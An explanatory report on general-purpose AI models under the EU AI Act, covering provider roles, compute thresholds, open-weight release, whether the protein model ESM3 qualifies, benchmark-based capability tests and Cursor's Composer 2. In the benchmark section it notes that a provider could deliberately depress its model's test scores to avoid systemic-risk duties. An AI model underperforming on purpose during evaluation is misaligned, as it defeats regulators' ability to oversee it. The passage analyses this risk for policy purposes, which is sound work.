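# General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: unsettled questions of definition, open-source release and oversight

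## How general-purpose models reach users, and what EU law asks of each party

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers fixed by training (the parameters, or weights) and the code to run them. It is a component, and needs at least a user interface to become a system.

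Chapter V was a late addition to the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a law that covered only AI systems and sorted them by what people would use them for. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation in Europe), describes how this changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the legislative process. Lawmakers now had to deal with a product that had no particular purpose. Companies that hoped to build on such models argued that they could not answer for risks inside the model. The model makers replied that risks became real only when somebody put the model into a product. Lawmakers did not want each side to blame the other, so they gave the model makers duties of their own.

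The European Commission enforces those duties, and in July 2025 it explained how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

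### From the training run to the end user

If a company in California trains a language model and offers it to European customers, that company is the *provider*. A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2(1)(a), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in the Union and in third countries alike. The European Commission still regards the company as the provider if it pays a contractor to train the model, or uploads the model to a repository such as Hugging Face, where developers share models.

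*Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Commission's examples include offering it as a download, through a cloud service or through a chatbot on a website. They also include using the model, even if no one else has access to it, for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union.

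A firm in Lyon then downloads the Californian model and trains it further on French employment documents, which makes the firm a *downstream modifier*. It usually takes on none of the provider's duties. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and its rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new data.

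A Dutch software house then builds the Lyon version into a program that sorts job applications. This makes it a *downstream provider*, a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system, and its duties depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for systems, from minimal to unacceptable, and puts CV-sorting software in the high-risk group. An employer in Vienna buys the program and becomes a *deployer* by using it at work. A recruiter reads the ranking, and an applicant's place in it may decide whether she gets an interview. The applicant has no duties under the Act.

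One company can also be the provider of both the model and the system. Suppose the Californians had supplied the model only outside the EU and had clearly ruled out its use in the EU. A company that nevertheless built it into a product and sold the product in the EU would then count as the provider of both.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office supervises both the model and the system if the same corporate group makes them, with some exceptions. The Dutch software house therefore answers to a national authority for its CV sorter. If the Californian company sold its own CV sorter, it would in principle answer to the AI Office for both the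 sorter and the model.

### The duties and their dates

Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties. The European Commission goes through them in its questions and answers on the guidelines.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its testing | Every provider, unless the open-source exemption applies | The AI Office, on request; national authorities can obtain it through the AI Office |
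| 53(1)(b) | Supply documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | Every provider, unless the open-source exemption applies | Downstream providers |
| 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Every provider | No named recipient; the duty protects rights holders |
| 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | Every provider | The public |
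| 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market | Providers outside the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies | The AI Office, which gains a contact inside the EU |
| 55 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Providers of systemic-risk models, open or closed | The AI Office and, for incidents, national authorities where appropriate |

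The *open-source exemption* in the table covers models released under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions, but never systemic-risk models. A *systemic-risk model* (in full, a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk) is one of the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the Union. A *serious incident* is an event such as a death, grave harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other adequate means.

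Most of these duties concern paperwork before and around release. Far fewer apply afterwards, and Meyers and colleagues found a gap there. A provider whose model is below the systemic-risk class has no duty under Chapter V to monitor the model after release or to report a serious incident, even a fatal one. A provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not warn other companies that have built on the model. If the CV sorter in Vienna goes badly wrong because of a fault in the model, neither the employer nor the software house has a duty to tell the model's provider in California.

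Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, which it says it spent cooperating with providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request that a provider reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice published on 3 August, that the AI Office had started work alongside national authorities. Xinhua had reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that the AI Office's task included the rules for general-purpose models.

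The third date, 2 August 2027, is the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. A provider that trains one of these models further in 2026 still has until then, because the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The Digital Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so these dates are unchanged. It did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as CV sorting and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, model providers already owe downstream providers documentation meant partly to help those providers meet their own duties, even though many of those duties for high-risk systems are still a year or more away.

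### Training compute and the two thresholds

To decide which models fall under which rules, the lawmakers and the Commission both rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a large language model of the usual design there is a simple approximation:

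C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words and fragments of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

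The Commission's guidelines include a worked case, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The result also depends on the amount of training data. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23. A provider may instead calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used.

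In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under Article 51(2) of the Act, which is binding, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore to be a systemic-risk model. A provider that reaches 10^25 FLOP, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model.

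For the lower threshold, providers count only the operations that directly change the model's parameters. For the higher one, they count nearly all the computation used to improve the model, including what they spend generating synthetic training data that they keep private, even samples they discard. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 10.4 × 10^24, which exceeds the higher threshold.

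Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, which means training it to imitate a big one, and the Commission lets them leave the big model's training compute out of the small model's total. Meyers and colleagues object that the small model may well inherit risks from the big one while its own total stays far below 10^25. They suggest also considering the number of users, arguing that risk grows with the number of people exposed. Their objection is a good one against the automatic presumption, but it has less force against the Act as a whole, because the Commission's power to designate models was meant for cases that the compute threshold misses.

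### API access and downloads

The Californian company in the example let others download its model. It could instead have kept the model on its own computers and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. The law treats both methods as placing the model on the market, but in practice they leave the parties with very different knowledge and means of control.

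A provider that offers its model through an API keeps the weights. It can log requests, refuse customers, forbid certain uses by contract and replace the model at short notice. The customer sees only the inputs and outputs. It can test the model but otherwise depends on the provider's documentation, so the duty to supply documentation under Article 53(1)(b) matters most to API customers.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whatever the licence says. People who download the weights can inspect them, train them further, remove safeguards and run the result on private machines. The original provider no longer sees what they do with the model and cannot recall the copies. The provider still knows things that downloaders don't, especially what the training data contained. Because publishing the weights reveals little about that data, the European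 Commission holds open-source providers to the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, while the exemption frees them from other documentation duties.

This difference affects enforcement. If the Commission gets an API provider to recall a model, the provider can switch it off for everybody, but the provider of an open-weight model can only take down its own download page, and existing copies stay where they are. The provider of an open-weight systemic-risk model must also keep track of serious incidents, yet it has no logs, and the Act does not require anyone downstream to tell it anything. Meyers and colleagues worry that this will discourage openness, because a company that releases its weights may still have duties connected with uses it can no longer observe.

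Who counts as having modified a model can also depend on who controls the weights. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API. The customer supplies the examples, but the provider runs the training on its own computers and keeps the altered weights. The Commission suggests in a footnote to the guidelines that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider is the modifier. Two firms could therefore run the same training on the same data but have different legal roles because one used an API and the other a downloaded copy.

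Google, Amazon and Microsoft run cloud platforms that give customers access to models from many developers. Meyers and colleagues counted more than 130 models on Google's platform and more than 1,700 on Microsoft's. Such a platform may be the only party able to warn every user of a faulty model, but it has no obvious role under the Act. The rules for "distributors" mainly cover systems, while these platforms mostly offer models. Calling the platform a provider makes little sense when the model is already on the market elsewhere, and a platform that only hosts a model could hardly document training it did not carry out. The Commission's guidelines settle the simplest case, in which a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository and remains the provider. They leave open what a platform that selects, hosts and sells access to models should do when something goes wrong.

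### The chain as drawn and the chain as it is

Meyers and colleagues argue in the CERRE paper that AI supply chains are more fluid than the line lawmakers pictured, which runs from model provider to system provider to deployer. Platforms are one example. Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, and a single product may send each question to whichever of several models will answer it best. In the extreme case, a supply chain exists only for a single request. Meyers and colleagues propose a principle of "value-chain neutrality", under which regulation should not favour one arrangement of companies over another without a clear reason. They would still make one party chiefly responsible before release, to avoid duplicate compliance work. After release, they would have every party share the information that others need to deal with an incident.

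The paper argues from examples and does not measure how many products have tangled supply chains. It concedes that it is too early to tell whether the industry will stay this way or settle into a few large models that supply everybody else. In the second case, the linear chain that lawmakers assumed would fit rather well. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, although the authors write in a personal capacity and their remarks on platforms would, if anything, bring those two companies more duties. The proposed remedy also carries a risk, because when a duty falls on everyone, each party can easily leave it to the others, and that was the dispute that produced Chapter V. The finding about incident information is better supported, because it rests on the text of the Act and holds whether the chain is linear or interconnected.

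### Four open questions

ESM3, a model of proteins, is the hard case in deciding which models Chapter V covers, because it is unclear whether a model whose subject is biology counts as "general-purpose".

When a developer releases a model openly and others modify it, it can be unclear who is responsible for it. Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, is a test case for when a modifier becomes a provider. The licences of the Llama and Kimi models raise the question of what counts as open source. An economic model of release decisions and statements by publishers on Hugging Face provide evidence of how developers respond to such rules.

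One unsettled question is which instruments can keep the rules current as the technology changes. The candidates are the Code of Practice and the slower, more binding instruments that the Commission could use in its place.

Another open question is how regulators can observe the effects of these models on society. A break-in by OpenAI agents tests how sudden, identifiable incidents are reported and how the AI Office handles its first months with its new powers. The sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok test whether anyone is monitoring harm that spreads through ordinary use.

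## The protein model ESM3 and the definition of a general-purpose model

Every duty in Chapter V depends on whether a model is a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63). The model behind a chatbot clearly is one, but the answer is much less clear for ESM3, a model for designing proteins that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. ESM3 is large, and biologists can use it for several tasks, but it cannot write an email or summarise a contract.

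### Article 3(63), clause by clause

The definition begins with "an AI model", a term the Act leaves undefined. It then mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the developer hides parts of the data and the model learns to predict them. The word "including" introduces this clause as an example, so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

The two most important requirements are that the model display "significant generality" and that it be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Lawmakers did not define either phrase or explain how well a model must perform to be competent, what makes two tasks distinct, or whether breadth within a single subject is enough.

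The other parts of the definition are easier to apply. It covers a model regardless of how the provider places it on the market. It requires that other companies be able to integrate the model into a variety of systems. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Two recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) support different answers about ESM3. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general and as able to do a wide range of tasks. ESM3 meets the numerical threshold. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video, and ESM3 does not fit that description.

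### The Commission's test

The European Commission's guidelines use an "indicative criterion" to identify general-purpose models, because the Commission decided that it could not feasibly list the tasks such a model must be able to do. A model meets the criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Speech counts as language, and computer code counts as text.

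In exceptional cases, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that does not meet it can still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The criterion is therefore a rule of thumb, and classification still depends on the definition in Article 3(63).

The Commission chose training compute because many companies have to check whether they are covered, and the check should be simple. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that a provider can estimate. The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP because developers use roughly that much to train a model with a billion parameters, the size in recital 98, on a large amount of data. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion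 tokens, while a model with ten billion parameters needs only 1.7 trillion. The Commission changed the figure it had proposed in its consultation after deciding that several smaller models on its reference list were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It expects to keep looking for other criteria, especially ones that smaller companies could apply easily, and may take benchmark results into account. Compute measures how much arithmetic went into training, and a chess program can use as much of it as a chatbot. The second part of the criterion, which concerns the kind of output a model generates, is meant to separate them. The Commission reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind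 of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It regards images and video as narrower but still flexible enough to include.

The guidelines contain a series of worked examples, among them these:

| What the developer trained the model for | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | 10^24 | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
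| Text, but without a wide range of abilities | 10^22 | No, too little compute | Not general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes, it produces text | Not general-purpose if its tasks are narrow |
| Music with sung lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, it produces speech | Not general-purpose if its tasks are narrow |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | Not general-purpose if its tasks are narrow |
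| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | Not general-purpose if its tasks are narrow |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | Not general-purpose if its tasks are narrow |

The criterion wrongly classifies speech transcription models as general-purpose, which the exception corrects. It rightly excludes chess and weather models, as the narrowness of their tasks confirms. But the Commission assumes that all these tasks are narrow without showing how anyone would establish this, which is the hard part for a model like ESM3.

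In its image example, the Commission also mistakenly treats a program that sharpens photographs as meeting the criterion, which requires images generated from text. Such a program starts from a photograph. The list of outputs is therefore less precise than it appears.

### ESM3 under the test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of the model, describes how the developers turned the sequence, structure and function of each protein into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. A user can supply any mixture of the three and have ESM3 complete the rest, so the same model can predict a shape from a sequence, propose a sequence for a shape, label a protein's function or generate a new protein.

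In the company's main demonstration, researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids from the core of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They tested 96 of its designs in the laboratory and picked a dim one that was unlike any known protein. They then had ESM3 develop that design further and tested another 96. The best of these was about as bright as natural versions, although its sequence was only 58% similar to the closest known fluorescent protein.

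*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), a preprint by EvolutionaryScale's researchers, reports that the largest ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the Commission's threshold. The usual approximation gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for that many parameters and tokens. The reported total is probably higher because the model trained on the same data more than once. It fits a training run of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or between two and three passes through the data.

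There are also versions with 7 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and only the smallest is open for download. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to this smallest version and conclude that even it is far above the threshold. That looks like a mistake, because the preprint gives the figure for the largest model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to be trained on the whole dataset about 165 times over to use that much compute. If it was trained on the same 1.8 trillion tokens as the large one, it would have used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well under 10^23.

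The mistake matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their argument on the open version, which is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run. That version probably meets neither part of the criterion, and the one that clearly meets the compute part is available only through an API with safety filtering.

ESM3's output does not meet the criterion, because the Commission's reasons for singling out language make sense only for human language. Qureshi and colleagues read the guidelines the same way, although an amino-acid sequence is a string of letters and EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 a "frontier language model for the life sciences". They slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 never receives human-language input, since users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, but accepting a list of biological labels is far from being able to hold a conversation. Even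 the 98-billion-parameter ESM3 is therefore not a general-purpose model under the criterion, unless it falls under the exception.

### The argument for covering it

Qureshi and colleagues, more cautious in their conclusion than in their title, find that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way and argue that it should.

They first assess the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

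ESM3 plainly meets the integration clause because other software can build on it. Even its smallest version exceeds the one billion parameters that recital 98 gives as an indicator of generality. Its tasks include generating sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences that fit a structure, annotating functions and improving designs step by step, with little retraining for each. Article 3(63) does not expressly require tasks to come from different subjects.

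The last part of the argument concerns the Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the type of inputs and outputs, with biological sequences as an example. Recital 110 mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons. Qureshi and colleagues infer from these provisions that lawmakers wanted the power to cover models like ESM3.

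### Are its tasks too narrow?

All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, so it may not count as general-purpose. The Commission gives weather modelling as an example of a narrow purpose, even though a weather model may forecast temperature, wind and rain. Whether ESM3 does five tasks or one depends on how finely one divides them. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) observes that defining a "wide range" of tasks requires defining a "task". If the division is fine enough, almost any large model is general-purpose. Recital 98 doesn't settle the question either, because read literally it would also cover a chess model with a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data.

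Supporters of wider coverage can point to the variety of uses for ESM models, though this is better evidence for the breadth of the model family than of ESM3 itself. EvolutionaryScale lists research in which scientists used ESM models to improve antibodies, flag dangerous variants of the COVID virus and predict the clinical effects of mutations. The scientists used several earlier models, some of which they had trained further for these tasks.

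Annex XIII also can't make up for ESM3's lack of generality, because Article 51 applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The annex's mention of biological sequences doesn't have to refer to models like ESM3, since it would fit a large language model that can also write genetic code. ESM3 would also have trouble meeting the comparison with "the most advanced models". Qureshi and colleagues call it state-of-the-art in protein design, but the Act does not divide the comparison by field. The European Commission also expects the required level to rise as models improve, so a model from 2024 becomes harder to designate on its capabilities every year. ESM3 could still be designated for its impact, for which the evidence is the set of subjective ratings.

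Qureshi and colleagues present the guidelines as stricter than they are. They find no clear way for a model without human language to qualify, but they do not discuss the exception for models that fail the criterion and are general anyway. The Commission could apply that exception to ESM3 without amending the guidelines. It would have to accept that breadth within protein science is enough and explain why breadth within meteorology is not. Under the current texts, ESM3 is more likely than not to fall outside Chapter V.

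General-purpose status alone would do little for biosecurity, since it brings mainly paperwork. Only designation would oblige the provider to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, starting when the Commission notified it of the decision. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. For the large model, the duty might lead to stricter conditions on API access, but it could not bring back copies of the small one. The Commission would also have to establish who the provider now is, because Biohub, a biology research organisation, offers both a hosted API and the weights on its *ESM3* page.

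Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 straight away.
- It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for breadth within a specialised field.
- Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
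- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

They prefer designation together with new guidelines, mainly because it would be quick. Amending Article 51 would be slow but would fit the problem better, because the worry about ESM3 is that it may be dangerous. A test for breadth within a field would include harmless weather models and miss a dangerous model that did only one thing. On 1 May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines still carried only the text of 18 July 2025, so the Commission had not revised the criterion there.

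### Measuring abilities instead of compute

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts how regulators might measure generality and capability directly. The resulting studies do not represent the Commission's position, but they contain the most developed alternatives to using compute as the measure in this debate.

Burden and colleagues address the definition in Article 3(63). They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, inspired partly by the psychology of human intelligence, and select four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They recommend scoring a model on each ability with a procedure named ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels).

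ADeLe uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model first uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability every question demands. The model under test then answers the questions. For each ability, the evaluators group the questions by level of demand and leave out those that demand more of some other ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Since nobody can recruit enough people to check level 5, they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

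A regulator would then average the scores or require a pass in, say, three of the four areas. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but they describe 4.0 as a good match for what experts and users intuitively regard as general-purpose. Their average scores for some well-known models show what that would mean:

| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.0? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
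|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |

These results are hard to reconcile with the Act. A threshold of 4.0 would exclude GPT-4o, even though Burden and colleagues name it as a model that 4.0 rightly includes. It would also admit a model with 14 billion parameters and exclude one with 405 billion. A threshold of 3.0 would still exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, although a GPT-3.5 model ran ChatGPT when lawmakers decided they needed Chapter V. A threshold of 2.0 would include GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with a Llama model of only 3 billion parameters. The scores reflect how difficult a problem a model can solve, but the definition in Article 3(63) depends on how many kinds of task a model can do competently. A model that is mediocre at many tasks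 can therefore still be general.

Burden and colleagues don't say what the procedure would cost, but the computing would be cheap. If a model with ten billion parameters wrote 2,000 tokens per question, all 16,000 answers would take about 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^23 training operations that made the test necessary. A small provider would spend more on staff time to set up the test than on computing. The human comparisons would be expensive, but one organisation could collect them for all providers.

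Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, deal with the systemic-risk class. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a statistical method called principal component analysis can exploit this. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues applied it to 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard expert questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The first component captured 69% of the variation and gave this formula:

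Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

The letters a to d are a model's scores on the four benchmarks, in the order just given and written as fractions. GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, for a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's combined score as an illustrative threshold, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached it. The ranking hardly changed when they removed any one benchmark. This supports the order of the models but doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

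DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept with known faults, and this one is easy to fix. But a provider that wanted to avoid the extra duties could deliberately lower its model's score in the same way. The researchers suggest that if the regulator gets a much better score with the same method, the regulator's result should prevail.

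They pay more attention to cost than Burden and colleagues do. A provider would run MMLU-Pro first, as most already do, and could stop if the model scored below 65%. It would then run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed would go on to the remaining tests, which in the full proposal include two expensive benchmarks for AI agents. As a guide, each benchmark should require no more than $1,000 in API fees and three days' work by one skilled person. Six benchmarks at that limit would take $6,000 and 18 working days, though most small providers would stop after the first.

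Benchmarks are more accurate than compute, but they need regular updating. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend new benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and by July 2025 they already considered GPT-4o too weak a reference model. Compute is also more practical because a provider can estimate it before training begins, as the European Commission expects providers to do, while a benchmark can only be run on a model that already exists.

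Neither method would classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Burden and colleagues' protocol excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, and ESM3 could not be tested on the four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues used because it cannot process the questions. Better measurement of general ability would place ESM3 even more clearly outside the definition.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

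Applying any of these tests requires knowing which components belong to the model. Users reach the larger versions of ESM3 through safety filters, and a chatbot comes with standing instructions, search tools and stored documents. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents to see how others distinguish models from systems. They found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models. Most official definitions go back to the OECD. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's environment, but by 2024 it had widened the term to cover almost any function that turns inputs into outputs.

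Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model is the trained parameters together with their architecture, meaning the exact specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. A chatbot's standing instructions and any database it searches while answering therefore belong to the system. A small set of extra parameters trained and attached to an existing model belongs to the model. Filters are harder to classify because some have trained parameters of their own. Sun and colleagues classify these as part of the model "in some cases" but elsewhere treat output filters as part of the system.

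A company might connect ESM3 to a chatbot so that users can ask in plain English for an enzyme that breaks down plastic. Under this proposal, trained parts form a single model only if they produce one result together and cannot do so separately. ESM3 and the chatbot's language model each work alone, so the product is a system with two models, and ESM3 is no more general than before. But if the company trained one large network to both converse in English and design proteins, that network could well be a general-purpose model. Whether Chapter V covers the same dangerous ability could therefore depend on how engineers built the product.

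Capability tests make it even harder to separate the model from the system around it. Burden and colleagues point out that tools and interfaces change what a model can do, and they want regulators to specify which of these it may use during a test. The score then partly reflects the system, although the law classifies the model. The European Commission is clear that a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards such as safety filters, although these count towards its duty to reduce risk. ESM3's provider therefore could not rely on the filters on its API to avoid designation.

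The proposal from Sun and colleagues also makes it easier to see when a company has changed someone else's model, because further training alters the model and new standing instructions do not. Sun and colleagues do not try to settle how much training it takes to produce a new model with a new provider.

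## Cursor's Composer 2 and the question of when a modifier becomes a provider

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. Cursor did not mention at launch that it had built the model on another company's. Within hours, according to the investor Tunguz, a developer found that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

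Lee Robinson of Cursor then said, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), that roughly a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, describes the same disclosure as a split of compute, with one quarter from the base and three quarters from Cursor. The second version is more plausible, because the first would mean that Cursor had pretrained the model about three times as much as Moonshot had. It is also the more cautious assumption, because if Robinson meant pretraining alone, Cursor's later training would make its share of the total even larger.

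The European Commission uses the same ratio to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which followed later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only about 32 billion are active for any one token because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of parameters. Cursor had tested DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 as other possible bases. DeepSeek did better on two of the three tests, but Kimi was stronger in programming knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure.

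Cursor trained the model in two stages. The first was continued pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token in a large dataset that was mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning. Cursor set the model coding tasks in copies of its own editing environment, had it attempt each task several times, scored the attempts and adjusted the parameters to favour the better ones. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that produced the attempts. Cursor calculated the adjustments on its own training cluster and sent Fireworks the new weights after every step.

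Under this arrangement, Cursor fairly clearly modified the model, since it controlled what the new weights would be. Fireworks received copies of the weights to run. But a good part of the computation took place on Fireworks' chips, so an audit of Cursor's training cluster alone would undercount it.

### The one-third rule

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a modified model can count as a new one, but lawmakers did not specify when. The European Commission drew on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. For models, this means a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

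Since few companies could say with confidence whether a change is significant in this sense, the Commission added an indicative criterion:

M > B / 3

Here M is the training compute of the modification and B that of the original model. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If the modifier trains the same network in the ordinary way, the number of parameters cancels out:

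M / B ≈ (6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old

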